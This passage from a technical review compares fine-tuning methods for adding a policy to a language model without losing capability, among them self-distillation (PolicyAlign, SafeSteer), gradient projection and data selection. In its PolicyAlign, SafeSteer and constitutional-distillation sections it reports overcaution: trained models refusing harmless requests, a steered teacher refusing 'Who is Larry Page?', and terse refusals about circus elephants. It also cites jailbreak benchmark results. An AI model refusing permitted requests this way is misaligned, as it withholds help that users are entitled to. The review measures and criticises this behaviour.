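| SFT | 66.2 | 35.3 | 53.4 |
| SFT, then recovery by distillation | 66.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 66.8 | 64.5 |

Distillation recovered 45% of the lost IFEval points here, 38% after training on tool use, and 62% after training on medical questions. Thinking Machines recovered four of the six points it lost, a similar share of a much smaller loss. It therefore seems unwise to let a model deteriorate and rely on distillation to restore all the lost capability.

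The same study is relevant to company documents because the researchers taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model answered 9% of questions fully correctly after training on articles about the disasters, 80% after SFT on questions and answers about those articles, and 89% after SDFT. A model with the right article in its prompt got 91%, so a company that can find the relevant document for each question may not need to train at all.

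SDFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter model. Models trained with SDFT also sometimes used phrases such as "Based on the text..." when they had not been given a text.

The retention results from Hübotter and colleagues give only limited support to their caption's claim that on-policy methods "do not suffer from catastrophic forgetting". They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with a copy of the model that saw feedback on each attempt as the teacher. The average on four other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with their method, to 41.8 with GRPO and to 41.4 with SFT on the teacher's answers. Their method's average advantage over SFT is only one point, perhaps because the SFT answers came from a copy of the same model and were already close to what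 the student would write. On IFEval, SFT kept the most.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026) seriously challenges this explanation. It found that plain SFT forgets far less than earlier work reported if researchers choose its training settings for retention as well as for the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues chose theirs by the score on the new task alone, which may have made SFT look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues did try a smaller learning rate, which reduced forgetting but never reached the same score on the new task. On-policy data is probably a dependable way to limit forgetting, but it can't be the only one.

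*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a different explanation, finding that much of the damage comes from tokens where the training answer contradicts a confident prediction by the model. Ignoring those tokens during training nearly eliminated forgetting on its tests. This would be awkward for a custom policy, which is often meant to change what the model does confidently. When a student asks for a corrected paragraph, the tutor has to open with the first words of an explanation, which its starting model would not do. Ignoring those words in training could keep the tutor from learning to explain.

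Another option, which takes less compute, is to mix a few of the model's own answers from earlier tasks into SFT. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on a series of tasks. Without replay, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93. They fell by 2.29 with a 1% replay budget and by 0.65 with a 10% budget.

### When distillation fails or undoes the training

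Distilling from the original model has become a common way to recover capabilities lost in fine-tuning. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method on 200,000 general questions to restore a recommendation model, and *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) applies it to a shopping model. For a model that has learned a policy, however, the method carries a risk that Thinking Machines had no reason to test.

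Distilling from an earlier version of a model can undo improvements made since. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Li, Zuo and colleagues took a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning, and used its own earlier version as the teacher on mathematics problems. The student's score fell almost exactly to its old level. Distillation pulls the student towards the teacher whether the difference between them is damage or progress. If the tutoring company's recovery prompts include "please fix my paragraph", distilling from the starting model will train the tutor to edit essays again.

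Leaving out such prompts might not be enough. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the recovery prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, yet the model regained 74–99% of its lost ability to find answers in a passage and 81% of its losses across six tests. Recovery that spreads beyond the training prompts could also bring back behaviour that a policy was meant to remove. The paper warns that distillation "moves everything, including behavior that did not need repair." A company that uses the recovery stage should therefore repeat its adherence tests afterwards.

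One safeguard is to add a second teacher. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used the original model as the teacher on general prompts and the specialised model as the teacher on prompts from its speciality. For the tutor, the second teacher would be the policy-trained model, used on requests about essays.

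The plain two-teacher method recovered most of the IFEval score lost in role-play training, which had lowered it from 83.2% to 67.7%, by bringing it back to 79.7%. It recovered none of the loss from medical training, which had lowered the score from 84.7% to 49.0%; after the method was applied, the score was 48.1%. The two teachers' updates mostly pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out. The researchers then alternated them, with three recovery steps for each preservation step, and concentrated on the prompts where student and teacher differed most. This raised the role-play model's average on general tests from 43.8 to 49.1, compared with 53.4 for the original model, and also raised its role-play score.

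The choice of teacher also matters when the aim is to learn something new. Li and colleagues found that a stronger teacher can fail completely if it reasons too differently from the student, or if it offers nothing beyond what the student's training already covered. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, found the same pattern in October. Students closed 71% and 77% of the gap to teachers made by training the student further, but only 13–48% of the gap to larger models. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training can recover a teacher that starts close enough to the student. This is encouraging for recovery, where the teacher is a recent earlier version of the student. Starting with SFT on the teacher's answers fixed a failing run for Li and colleagues, but didn't help in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

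The teacher's grades also become less reliable as a student's answer grows, because the answer drifts into text that the teacher would never have produced. Li and colleagues tested this with unfinished answers and found that accuracy improved by 37 points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only two after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 and above. These experiments were all on mathematics, and none of the studies included conversations in which a user presses an assistant over many turns to break a rule.

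## Teaching a policy by self-distillation: PolicyAlign

Thinking Machines used an earlier version of a model as the teacher to restore abilities the model had lost. A copy of the model can also teach it a new rule, provided the copy has that rule in its prompt. PolicyAlign, published in June 2026 by a team from Alibaba's Qwen application group and two other institutions, works this way. It requires only the text of a safety policy, with no example answers or preference pairs. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method cut unsafe answers from 31.5% to 7.0% and left scores on knowledge, science and mathematics roughly unchanged. It also doubled the share of harmless requests that the model failed to answer in full.

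The method is meant for rules that arrive before anyone has collected training data. Wu and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in early 2026. Chinese authorities issued safety rules for it in March, when training examples were still scarce.

### From policy to training

A strong model such as GPT-5.4 reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it, varying their topic, severity and wording. For the writing tutor, these would be requests to correct, rewrite or compose part of an essay.

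Some of the requests are useless for training, because the model already handles them well or because they make little sense. PolicyAlign therefore scores each request x. The model answers it twice, once without the policy (answer y₁) and once with the policy in its prompt (answer y₂). The model without the policy then rates both answers:

s(x) = ℓ(y₁ | x) − ℓ(y₂ | x),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. PolicyAlign keeps the requests with the highest scores. With invented numbers for the tutor, the calculation looks like this.

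| Request | ℓ of the answer without the policy | ℓ of the answer with the policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct this paragraph of my essay." | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| "Write my answer for me, the exam ends in ten minutes." | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| "Is this sentence a run-on?" | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

A score of 1.2 means that, per token, the model's usual answer is about 3.3 times (e^1.2) as probable as the one the policy requires. The exam request scores low because the model tends to decline it anyway.

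The score measures how much the policy changes an answer, not whether the change is an improvement. If the policy made the tutor refuse to explain grammar, a grammar question would score high too. Because the generator writes only requests that violate the policy, the training never rewards the model for helping with requests the policy allows.

PolicyAlign trains the student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The student answers each request without the policy in its prompt, and the teacher scores that answer with the policy in its own prompt.

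Teacher and student start as the same model, and the teacher follows the student slowly:

teacher's weights ← 0.99 × (teacher's weights) + 0.01 × (student's weights).

With one such update per step, the original weights still make up 61% of the teacher after 50 steps (0.99⁵⁰) and 37% after 100. The teacher improves as the student does, without following every noisy update, but it also picks up the student's faults, such as a tendency to refuse too readily.

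### Capability held, but over-refusal rose

Wu and colleagues adapted the policy for their main test from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative-AI risk profile. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Unsafe answers (average of four tests) | Full compliance with harmless requests | Capability (average of three tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.52 | 94.4 | 43.79 |
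| Policy in the prompt | 19.29 | 85.2 | 44.86 |
| SFT | 8.03 | 81.6 | 38.04 |
| Reinforcement learning with a policy-based reward | 7.50 | 82.0 | 43.62 |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95 | 88.8 | 44.58 |

Nearly all the improvement in safety is on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's training. The starting model already gave unsafe answers to just 2.2% and 0.6% of requests in two tests without jailbreaks. On the two jailbreak tests, PolicyAlign reduced the share of unsafe answers from 62.3% to 12.4% (WildJailbreak) and from 61.0% to 15.4% (Fortress).

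Putting the policy in the prompt left these rates at 33.3% and 43.2%, so training clearly beat prompting here. It's a little surprising that the student did so much better than a model given the teacher's prompt. One likely reason is that the teacher improves during training, so by the end the student is learning from a stricter model than the starting one with the policy in its prompt. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-14B, which gave 7.5% unsafe answers with prompting and 3.0% with PolicyAlign.

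The lead over reinforcement learning on safety is too small to mean much. On Fortress it is one point, which is about five requests out of 500. PolicyAlign's real advantage over the other trained models is that it refuses less. (Null-space training, another of the baselines, did about as well as reinforcement learning.)

Even so, over-refusal rose. The compliance figures come from XSTest's 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. The starting model did not fully comply with 14 of them, and the PolicyAlign model did not fully comply with 28. Over-refusal also rose in the other three models that Wu and colleagues trained.

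| Model | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Change in capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 10.0% | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 11.2% | +0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.6% | 9.6% | +0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.2% | 12.4% | +0.66 |

A company that tested only capability would have concluded that the training cost its users nothing.

Adding allowed requests to the training set, the obvious remedy, might increase refusals if this teacher answers them. With the policy in their prompts, all four models refused even more than the PolicyAlign students did, and Llama's compliance with harmless requests fell to 68.8%. The starting model *without* the policy would probably be a better teacher for allowed requests.

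The capability gains are within noise. Qwen2.5-7B gained about four questions on GPQA and four problems on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics, and lost half a point on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The loss from SFT is larger than noise, with the model solving 65 fewer of the 500 mathematics problems. But SFT used answers written by another model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training method or the source of the answers caused the loss. None of the three tests measures instruction following, the ability that collapsed when Thinking Machines trained on documents.

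The filter roughly halved the share of unsafe answers. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the same number of requests at random, that share rose from 12.4% to 25.9% on WildJailbreak and from 15.8% to 28.0% on Fortress, while compliance with harmless requests was similar. Without the filter, PolicyAlign would have been less safe than SFT, which gave unsafe answers 13.7% of the time on WildJailbreak and 17.8% on Fortress. The paper does not say whether the SFT examples went through the same filter, so PolicyAlign's lead on safety may come more from the choice of requests than from distillation. PolicyAlign beat SFT with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training examples, and both improved with more data.

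### Professional codes as policies

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on three professional codes, which they first rewrote as instructions for a model: the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, the American Bar Association's rules of conduct, and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals. GPT-4o graded answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

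- **Medicine:** average harmfulness fell from 1.75 to 1.10. Accuracy on medical exam questions went from 58.9% to 57.3%, compared with 46.0% after SFT.
- **Law:** harmfulness fell from 3.94 to 2.08 on one of two tests, and the model complied with 98.5% of harmless requests.
- **Finance:** harmfulness fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on one test and from 1.93 to 1.13 on another. Accuracy on questions about company accounts stayed at 42.0%, while SFT reduced it to 35.3%. Compliance with harmless requests was 99.3%, compared with 85.6% after SFT.

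These averages are hard to convert into a violation rate. A score of 2.08 could mean that most answers were slightly harmful, or that 27% scored 5 and the rest scored 1. The averages also don't measure adherence to the codes. Some of the codes' rules, such as the one on lawyers' fees, don't apply to a chatbot's answers. The tests show that the model became less willing to help with legal or financial wrongdoing, which is only part of what the codes require.

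Every test used single requests, but PBSuite found far more violations in adversarial conversations. The main models are also old. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, and Qwen3-4B, the newest, from 2025. The method isn't restricted to safety, but Wu and colleagues did not try a rule like the tutor's, which requires a different kind of help rather than a refusal. They also note that they gave the teacher a clear policy, whereas real policies may be long, ambiguous or overlapping.

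### Ten GPU-hours, and the rest of the bill

The main training run had 50 steps with 128 answers each, and each answer had at most 512 tokens. The student therefore wrote at most

50 × 128 × 512 = 3,276,800 tokens.

The runs on professional codes had 100 steps, so their maximum is twice as high. Wu and colleagues report an average of about 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the 7B models and 16 hours for the 14B models. At an illustrative $2 an hour, 10 hours cost $20, or 2% of the $1,000 budgeted in the tutor's sheet for a change to the rule.

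The token count leaves out:

- rewriting the policy as instructions
- having a strong model write the requests
- two answers and two ratings for every candidate request, including those the filter rejects
- the teacher's reading of the policy and of every answer
- human checks of the requests
- trial runs to choose the settings
- tests of adherence, over-refusal and capability, including the judges' fees

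With a 3,000-token policy, the teacher processes up to 6,400 × 3,512 tokens, or about 22 million, nearly seven times as many as the student generates. Software can process the policy once and reuse the result, but must do so again when the teacher's weights change at the next step. Labour and testing probably still cost a company more than the computing, as with SpecAlign.

### When the teacher's extra context does harm

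A teacher with a policy in its prompt may be a worse teacher in ways that PolicyAlign's tests would miss. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that also reads images, using a teacher with a safety constitution in its prompt. Safe answers rose from 70.4% to 91.7% on one test. But when judges compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's for helpfulness, the trained model won only 25% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

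The answers had become short and formulaic. When asked about an image of circus elephants, the starting model described the training methods and explained why experts consider them abusive, while the trained model began by saying it couldn't help. Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher, which gave shorter and more cautious answers when given the constitution. Training with reverse KL then amplified this tendency.

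XSTest would catch the refusals, but it wouldn't catch answers that comply fully and are still much less useful than before. Multiple-choice and mathematics questions wouldn't catch those either. A company that uses PolicyAlign should therefore also compare the old and new models' answers to ordinary requests side by side.

To fix this, Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher, with the constitution in its context, on a mixture of the starting model's own answers and safe answers that the starting model had rewritten in its own style. Students trained from this teacher won 81% of the helpfulness comparisons and 78% of the safety comparisons. The whole procedure took about 440 GPU-hours, so it loses much of PolicyAlign's advantage in compute.

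Self-distillation may pose a different risk for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five such models on mathematics problems, using a copy of each model as its teacher and including a worked solution in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse at competition mathematics, losing between 0.8 and 6.4 points. The largest loss was 17% of the starting score.

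To find the cause, Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different teachers.

| Teacher | Average score on three competitions |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, given only the problem | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, given the problem and a solution | 35.0% |
| A copy of the student, given the problem and a solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when its prompt did not include the solution, so the damage came from the extra context rather than from distillation itself. Giving teachers only the final answer did less harm than giving them the full solution.

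Kaur and colleagues call their proposed mechanism fork suppression. A fork is a point in the reasoning where several continuations are plausible; they count a position as a fork if the teacher gives every token a probability below 25%. Words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" often mark these points. A model with the solution in its prompt has little need for such words, so it gives them a low probability, and the student learns to avoid them. In one chain of thought that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. For Qwen3-4B, adding the solution to the prompt reduced the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%.

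The student then stops checking its work, which it still needs to do because it has no solution to consult. The losses are consistent with this. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models matched or beat their starting models, but they fell behind at 32,000 tokens and above, where long reasoning usually helps. Training with the chain of thought switched off barely changed Qwen3-4B's average, which went from 59.1% to 59.0%. Two ordinary instruction-tuned models improved slightly.

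Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that fork suppression *causes* the losses, but a separate experiment makes this more plausible. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning four models on 800 of their own chains of thought, written without any expressions of doubt. All four did worse on a test of 30 competition problems, and the strongest fell from 50% to 30%. In November, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) confirmed that giving a teacher the solution can make it worse. Students whose teacher had only the problem outscored those whose teacher also had the solution by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points at three model sizes.

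These findings don't refute PolicyAlign, but its capability tests could not have detected the damage Kaur and colleagues found, because the tests allowed at most 1,024 tokens per answer. A policy, unlike a solution, doesn't give the answer away, and a safety policy may even encourage hesitation. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher with safety instructions often predicted "But" or "Wait" where the student had begun to comply.

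Their results for reasoning models are accordingly milder. Plain self-distillation from such a teacher lowered average scores on mathematics, science and programming by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.7 for Qwen3-4B and 0.6 for a 7B DeepSeek model. Over-refusal rose in all three, from 0.2% to 6.8% in Qwen3-1.7B. These results follow the same pattern as PolicyAlign's, with slightly larger losses of capability.

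### Distilling fewer tokens

Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the gap between the student and a teacher that has the policy in its prompt. Of those tokens, 71% were unrelated to safety. Many were punctuation or words like "the", which differed only because the prompt had changed the teacher's style. Training could skip changes that have nothing to do with the policy.

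They therefore trained only on tokens that signal a turn towards refusal, a check for risk or a mention of harm. They also cut off each answer at the point where the teacher could no longer reliably steer it back to safety. This reduced the training tokens per answer for Qwen3-1.7B from 654 to about 7. Safe answers rose to 91.2%, compared with 83.5% for plain self-distillation, and the reasoning average was 1.2 points higher. But over-refusal in the DeepSeek model rose to 14.6%, nearly three times the rate after plain self-distillation.

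Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, published in the same month as PolicyAlign, restrict the training further and use no written policy at all. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a "refusal direction", and add it to the activations at one layer. The resulting teacher refuses nearly everything, including the question "Who is Larry Page?" They then list the 50 tokens whose probability this raises most consistently, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", and train the student on only 100 harmful requests with the loss

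Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ],

where p is the student, q is the teacher, and the sum runs over those 50 tokens alone.

Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary changes where the loss is lowest. Ordinary reverse KL is lowest when the two models agree. Here the derivative for each token is log(p/q) + 1, which is zero at p = q/e, so the loss pulls the student's probability p towards only about 37% of the teacher's probability q. This may help keep the student from becoming as extreme as its teacher. When Li and colleagues removed this effect by rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to 1, Qwen2.5-7B became safer but lost three points of capability.

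With the normal loss, the same model's unsafe answers fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and its capability average rose from 68.9 to 69.2. These figures aren't comparable with PolicyAlign's, because the tests contained few jailbreaks and the starting rate was already low. Without the token restriction, this model's average on mathematics and programming was only 0.9 points lower, but Llama-3.2-3B's was 3.9 points lower. The results also weaken when answers are sampled more randomly, at a temperature of 1 instead of 0. Llama-3.2-3B's capability average then fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

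Li and colleagues found no over-refusal, but they tested only ordinary requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. They did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, on which PolicyAlign did worse.

They also argue that steering a teacher works better than prompting it, because 4.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were unsafe with a safety prompt and none were when it was steered. But their prompt was only two sentences long, and a teacher that refuses everything will score well on harmful requests. Such a model could not teach the tutor to edit an email to a teacher but leave an essay alone. A company could use a restricted loss with a teacher that follows a written policy, if it can identify which tokens matter. Identifying them is feasible when the policy calls for a refusal, but much harder for the tutor, because the words of a corrected paragraph depend on the original.

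## Protecting capability during the update: gradient projection and its rivals

Self-distillation limits the damage from training by changing what the model learns from. Gradient projection keeps the examples and the loss function but changes each weight update. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which estimates which weight changes would affect general ability and removes them from every update. It works with both SFT and DPO. In the paper's experiments, OGPSA preserved more ability than ordinary training, but the paper does not compare it with ordinary training at a range of learning rates, and a lower learning rate can prevent much of the same loss of ability.

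### How the projection works

A model's weights form a long list of numbers, θ. The gradient of a loss has one number per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training computes the gradient s of the policy loss and changes the weights by Δ = −ηs, a small step in the opposite direction, where η is the learning rate.

OGPSA also computes gradients for general ability. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 examples of truthful ones, and computed the gradient of the model's loss on a batch from each set. For one such reference gradient g, the method works like this:

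1. Scale g to length 1, which gives u = g/|g|.
2. Measure how much of the policy gradient lies along u, which is s·u.
3. Subtract that part: s̃ = s − (s·u)u.
4. Take the step Δ = −ηs̃.

When there are several reference gradients, OGPSA first makes them perpendicular to one another, then subtracts the part of s that lies along each. It recomputes the reference gradients every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO.

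For a small step, the general loss L changes by approximately

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·Δ = −η g·s̃,

and

g·s̃ = g·s − (s·u)(g·u) = |g|(s·u) − (s·u)|g| = 0.

The general loss is therefore unchanged to first order. The policy loss still falls, by about η s·s̃ = η|s̃|², unless s is parallel to u.

Suppose the writing tutor had only two weights, currently (3, 4), and its general loss were ½(w₁² + w₂²). The gradient g is then (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u = g/5 = (0.6, 0.8). Let the policy gradient s be (−5, 0). Then s·u = −3, and s̃ = (−5, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3.2, 2.4). With η = 0.1, the two kinds of step compare as follows.

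| | Ordinary step | Projected step |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | (0.5, 0) | (0.32, −0.24) |
| Policy loss, to first order | −2.5 | −1.6 |
| General loss, to first order | +1.5 | 0 |
| General loss, exact | +1.625 | +0.08 |

The projected step makes 64% of the progress on the policy and does about 5% of the damage.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The remaining 0.08 arises because g changes as the weights move. This remainder equals half the squared step length in this example, so a step ten times as long would raise the general loss by 8. Taking ten steps of the original length, and recomputing g before each, would raise it by only 0.8.

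Recomputing the gradients also helped in the real experiments. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 0.8%. The model scored 1.0% when the reference gradients were computed once at the start, and 3.6% when they were recomputed every 30 steps.

The guarantee also covers only the reference data. Suppose the two-weight tutor can translate, and the gradient of its translation loss is (0, −5). The ordinary step doesn't affect translation, but the projected step raises the translation loss by 1.2. A real model has billions of weights, which leaves far more room to avoid such conflicts. But OGPSA protects only two directions among those billions, and an ability whose gradient points elsewhere is unprotected.

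The choice of reference data sometimes mattered surprisingly little. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems, the SimpleQA score still recovered to 3.4%. With helpful answers alone, it recovered only to 1.2%. Perhaps the safety examples teach the model to refuse, while gradients from questions with definite answers share a component that favours answering. If so, the projection may be limiting the spread of refusals more than it protects particular knowledge. Sun and colleagues leave measuring how the gradients conflict to future work.

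The derivation also assumes the step points exactly along −s̃. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can tilt it back towards g.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The preferred answers were refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives percentages for Qwen after SFT followed by DPO. "Mixed data" means they added 10,000 general examples to the training.

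| Test | Starting model | Ordinary training | Mixed data | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of toxic requests (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
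| HHH (choosing the more helpful or honest answer) | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |

OGPSA recovered nearly all the lost instruction following with almost no loss of safety. It would still fail the tutor's requirement sheet, which allows a drop of at most 2 points on any test, because scores on GPQA, MMLU and AdvGLUE all fell by more than 2 points. The trade-off was worse on Llama. IFEval fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with ordinary training and to 57.7% with OGPSA, but the model refused only 45.8% of toxic requests with OGPSA, compared with 59.4% with ordinary training.

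The paper's headline figure makes the method look better than these scores do. On Qwen, the method raises the "average gain" over ten tests from 33.98% to 42.74%. The gain averages *relative* changes, so the drop on SimpleQA without the method, from 3.33% to 0.53%, counts as an 84% loss, the same as a drop on MMLU from 73.5% to about 12%. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. Without it, the averages would be about 47% and 48%.

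None of the tests measures over-refusal, because Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest. The results therefore provide little evidence about adherence to a policy like the tutor's, where most of the difficulty lies in the allowed requests. The paper also has no error bars, and it gives two HHH scores, 90.0% and 87.1%, for what appears to be the same SFT model.

OGPSA adds a moderate amount of training time. Training took 1 hour 49 minutes with SFT, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with mixed data. If the run used all eight of the team's GPUs, OGPSA's extra 67 minutes over SFT would cost about $18 at $2 per GPU-hour. Memory may be a bigger obstacle for a small company, since two reference gradients for a model with 7 billion weights take 28 GB at 16 bits per number.

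### Protecting each layer's output

Null-space methods protect what each layer of the network produces, whereas OGPSA protects a loss. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the inputs the layer receives on general data. The method replaces the update ΔW with

ΔW (I − VVᵀ).

For any input x in that span, (I − VVᵀ)x = 0, so the layer's output doesn't change, however large the step. But varied general data produces inputs in nearly every direction, and protecting all those directions would leave the model unable to learn. In practice, such methods protect only the directions that the inputs use most, so the guarantee is approximate.

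Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), a method from December 2025, applies this idea to reinforcement learning by projecting the safety gradients into the null space of general tasks. The PolicyAlign experiments included null-space training as a baseline, but ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their capability average by only 0.2 points, so there was little capability loss to prevent.

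Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with SFT to compare OGPSA with Gradient Projection Memory, an older method that protects layer inputs. On IFEval, OGPSA scored 63.0%, Gradient Projection Memory 61.9%, and plain SFT 57.3%. The two protection methods were within a point of each other on jailbreak resistance. OGPSA did better on SimpleQA (3.6% vs. 1.1%) but refused fewer toxic requests (57.6% vs. 61.6%).

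### Choosing pairs that cause less forgetting

Some training examples may do more damage than others. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, published in August, rank preference pairs by risk and train on the safest 5% with ordinary DPO. Their method, BALIGN, adds up three risk scores for each pair:

- **Reference margin:** how strongly the starting model already prefers one answer to the other, measured by average log-probability per token.
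- **Length difference:** how many more tokens one answer has than the other. A large difference produces large updates that have little to do with quality.
- **Similarity:** how much the pair's vocabulary overlaps with that of general test data.

To check the scores, the researchers split the pairs into five equal groups by each score and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group separately. Training on the pairs with the smallest reference margins lowered general ability by 0.08 points, while training on those with the largest lowered it by 3.48. For length difference, the drops were 0.38 points for the smallest differences and 2.19 for the largest. Similarity had little effect on forgetting, but the model learned less from pairs with high overlap. Because all the groups were the same size, this is good evidence that the choice of data matters.

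The reference margin could be a problem for a custom policy. If the tutor's starting model strongly prefers the corrected paragraph to the explanation, the pair gets a high risk score, even though pairs like this teach the rule. BALIGN reduces the problem: for Llama, a margin in favour of the *wrong* answer counts a third as much as an equal margin in favour of the right one. A company should still check which pairs the filter removes.

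Kim and colleagues define forgetting as

F = C(starting model) − C(trained model),

where C is the mean score on a set of benchmarks, here MMLU, IFEval, ARC, HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They measure alignment by the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. This is a weak proxy for adherence, since a model can rank two answers correctly and still write a third that breaks the policy. The table shows the results for Llama, in percentage points.

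| Training data | Helpfulness: forgetting | Helpfulness: alignment gain | Harmlessness: forgetting | Harmlessness: alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 | 3.76 | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| A random 5% | 2.09 | 3.16 | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.86 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs already removes 61% of the forgetting on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Training on all the helpfulness pairs takes about 1,030 steps, compared with about 50 for 5% of them, so much of the damage probably came from training for too long. On harmlessness, BALIGN reduces forgetting by only 0.15 points more than random selection does, and a single HumanEval question changes the mean by 0.12. BALIGN's more distinctive result is that the model learned more from the 5% it selected than from the full set.

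A mean can also hide a large drop on one test. Suppose a tutor scores 80 on each of five tests before training, then 84 on four of them and 64 on IFEval afterwards. The mean is still 80, so F = 0, although the tutor has lost 16 points of instruction following. The real results include milder cases. After Llama was trained on harmlessness pairs chosen by LESS, another selection method, F was only 2.02, but IFEval had fallen by 6.1 points and GSM8K by 5.8, while HumanEval had risen by 3.0. This model would fail the tutor's sheet on both IFEval and GSM8K, even though its mean drop barely exceeds the 2-point limit.

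### The case for a smaller learning rate

The simplest way to protect capability is to lower the learning rate, η. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three small models on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, at two learning rates. They also tested their own method, TALR, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows averages over the three models. General ability was measured on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

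| Training | Learning rate | Medical accuracy | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.000005 | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| TALR | 0.000005 | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| SFT | 0.000001 | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| TALR | 0.000001 | 50.1% | 71.7% |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered medical accuracy by 2.4 points but left general ability 31 points higher. This preserved far more general ability than TALR did at the higher rate. One of the three models, Gemma3-4B, did better on both measures at the lower rate.

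Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the general loss for a fixed gain on the new task:

rise in general loss ≤ k₁ × gain + k₂ × gain² × λ,

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the last term but not k₁ × gain, so a low learning rate can't guarantee that nothing is lost. The two-weight example behaves in a similar way, with ten short steps doing a tenth of the damage of one long one.

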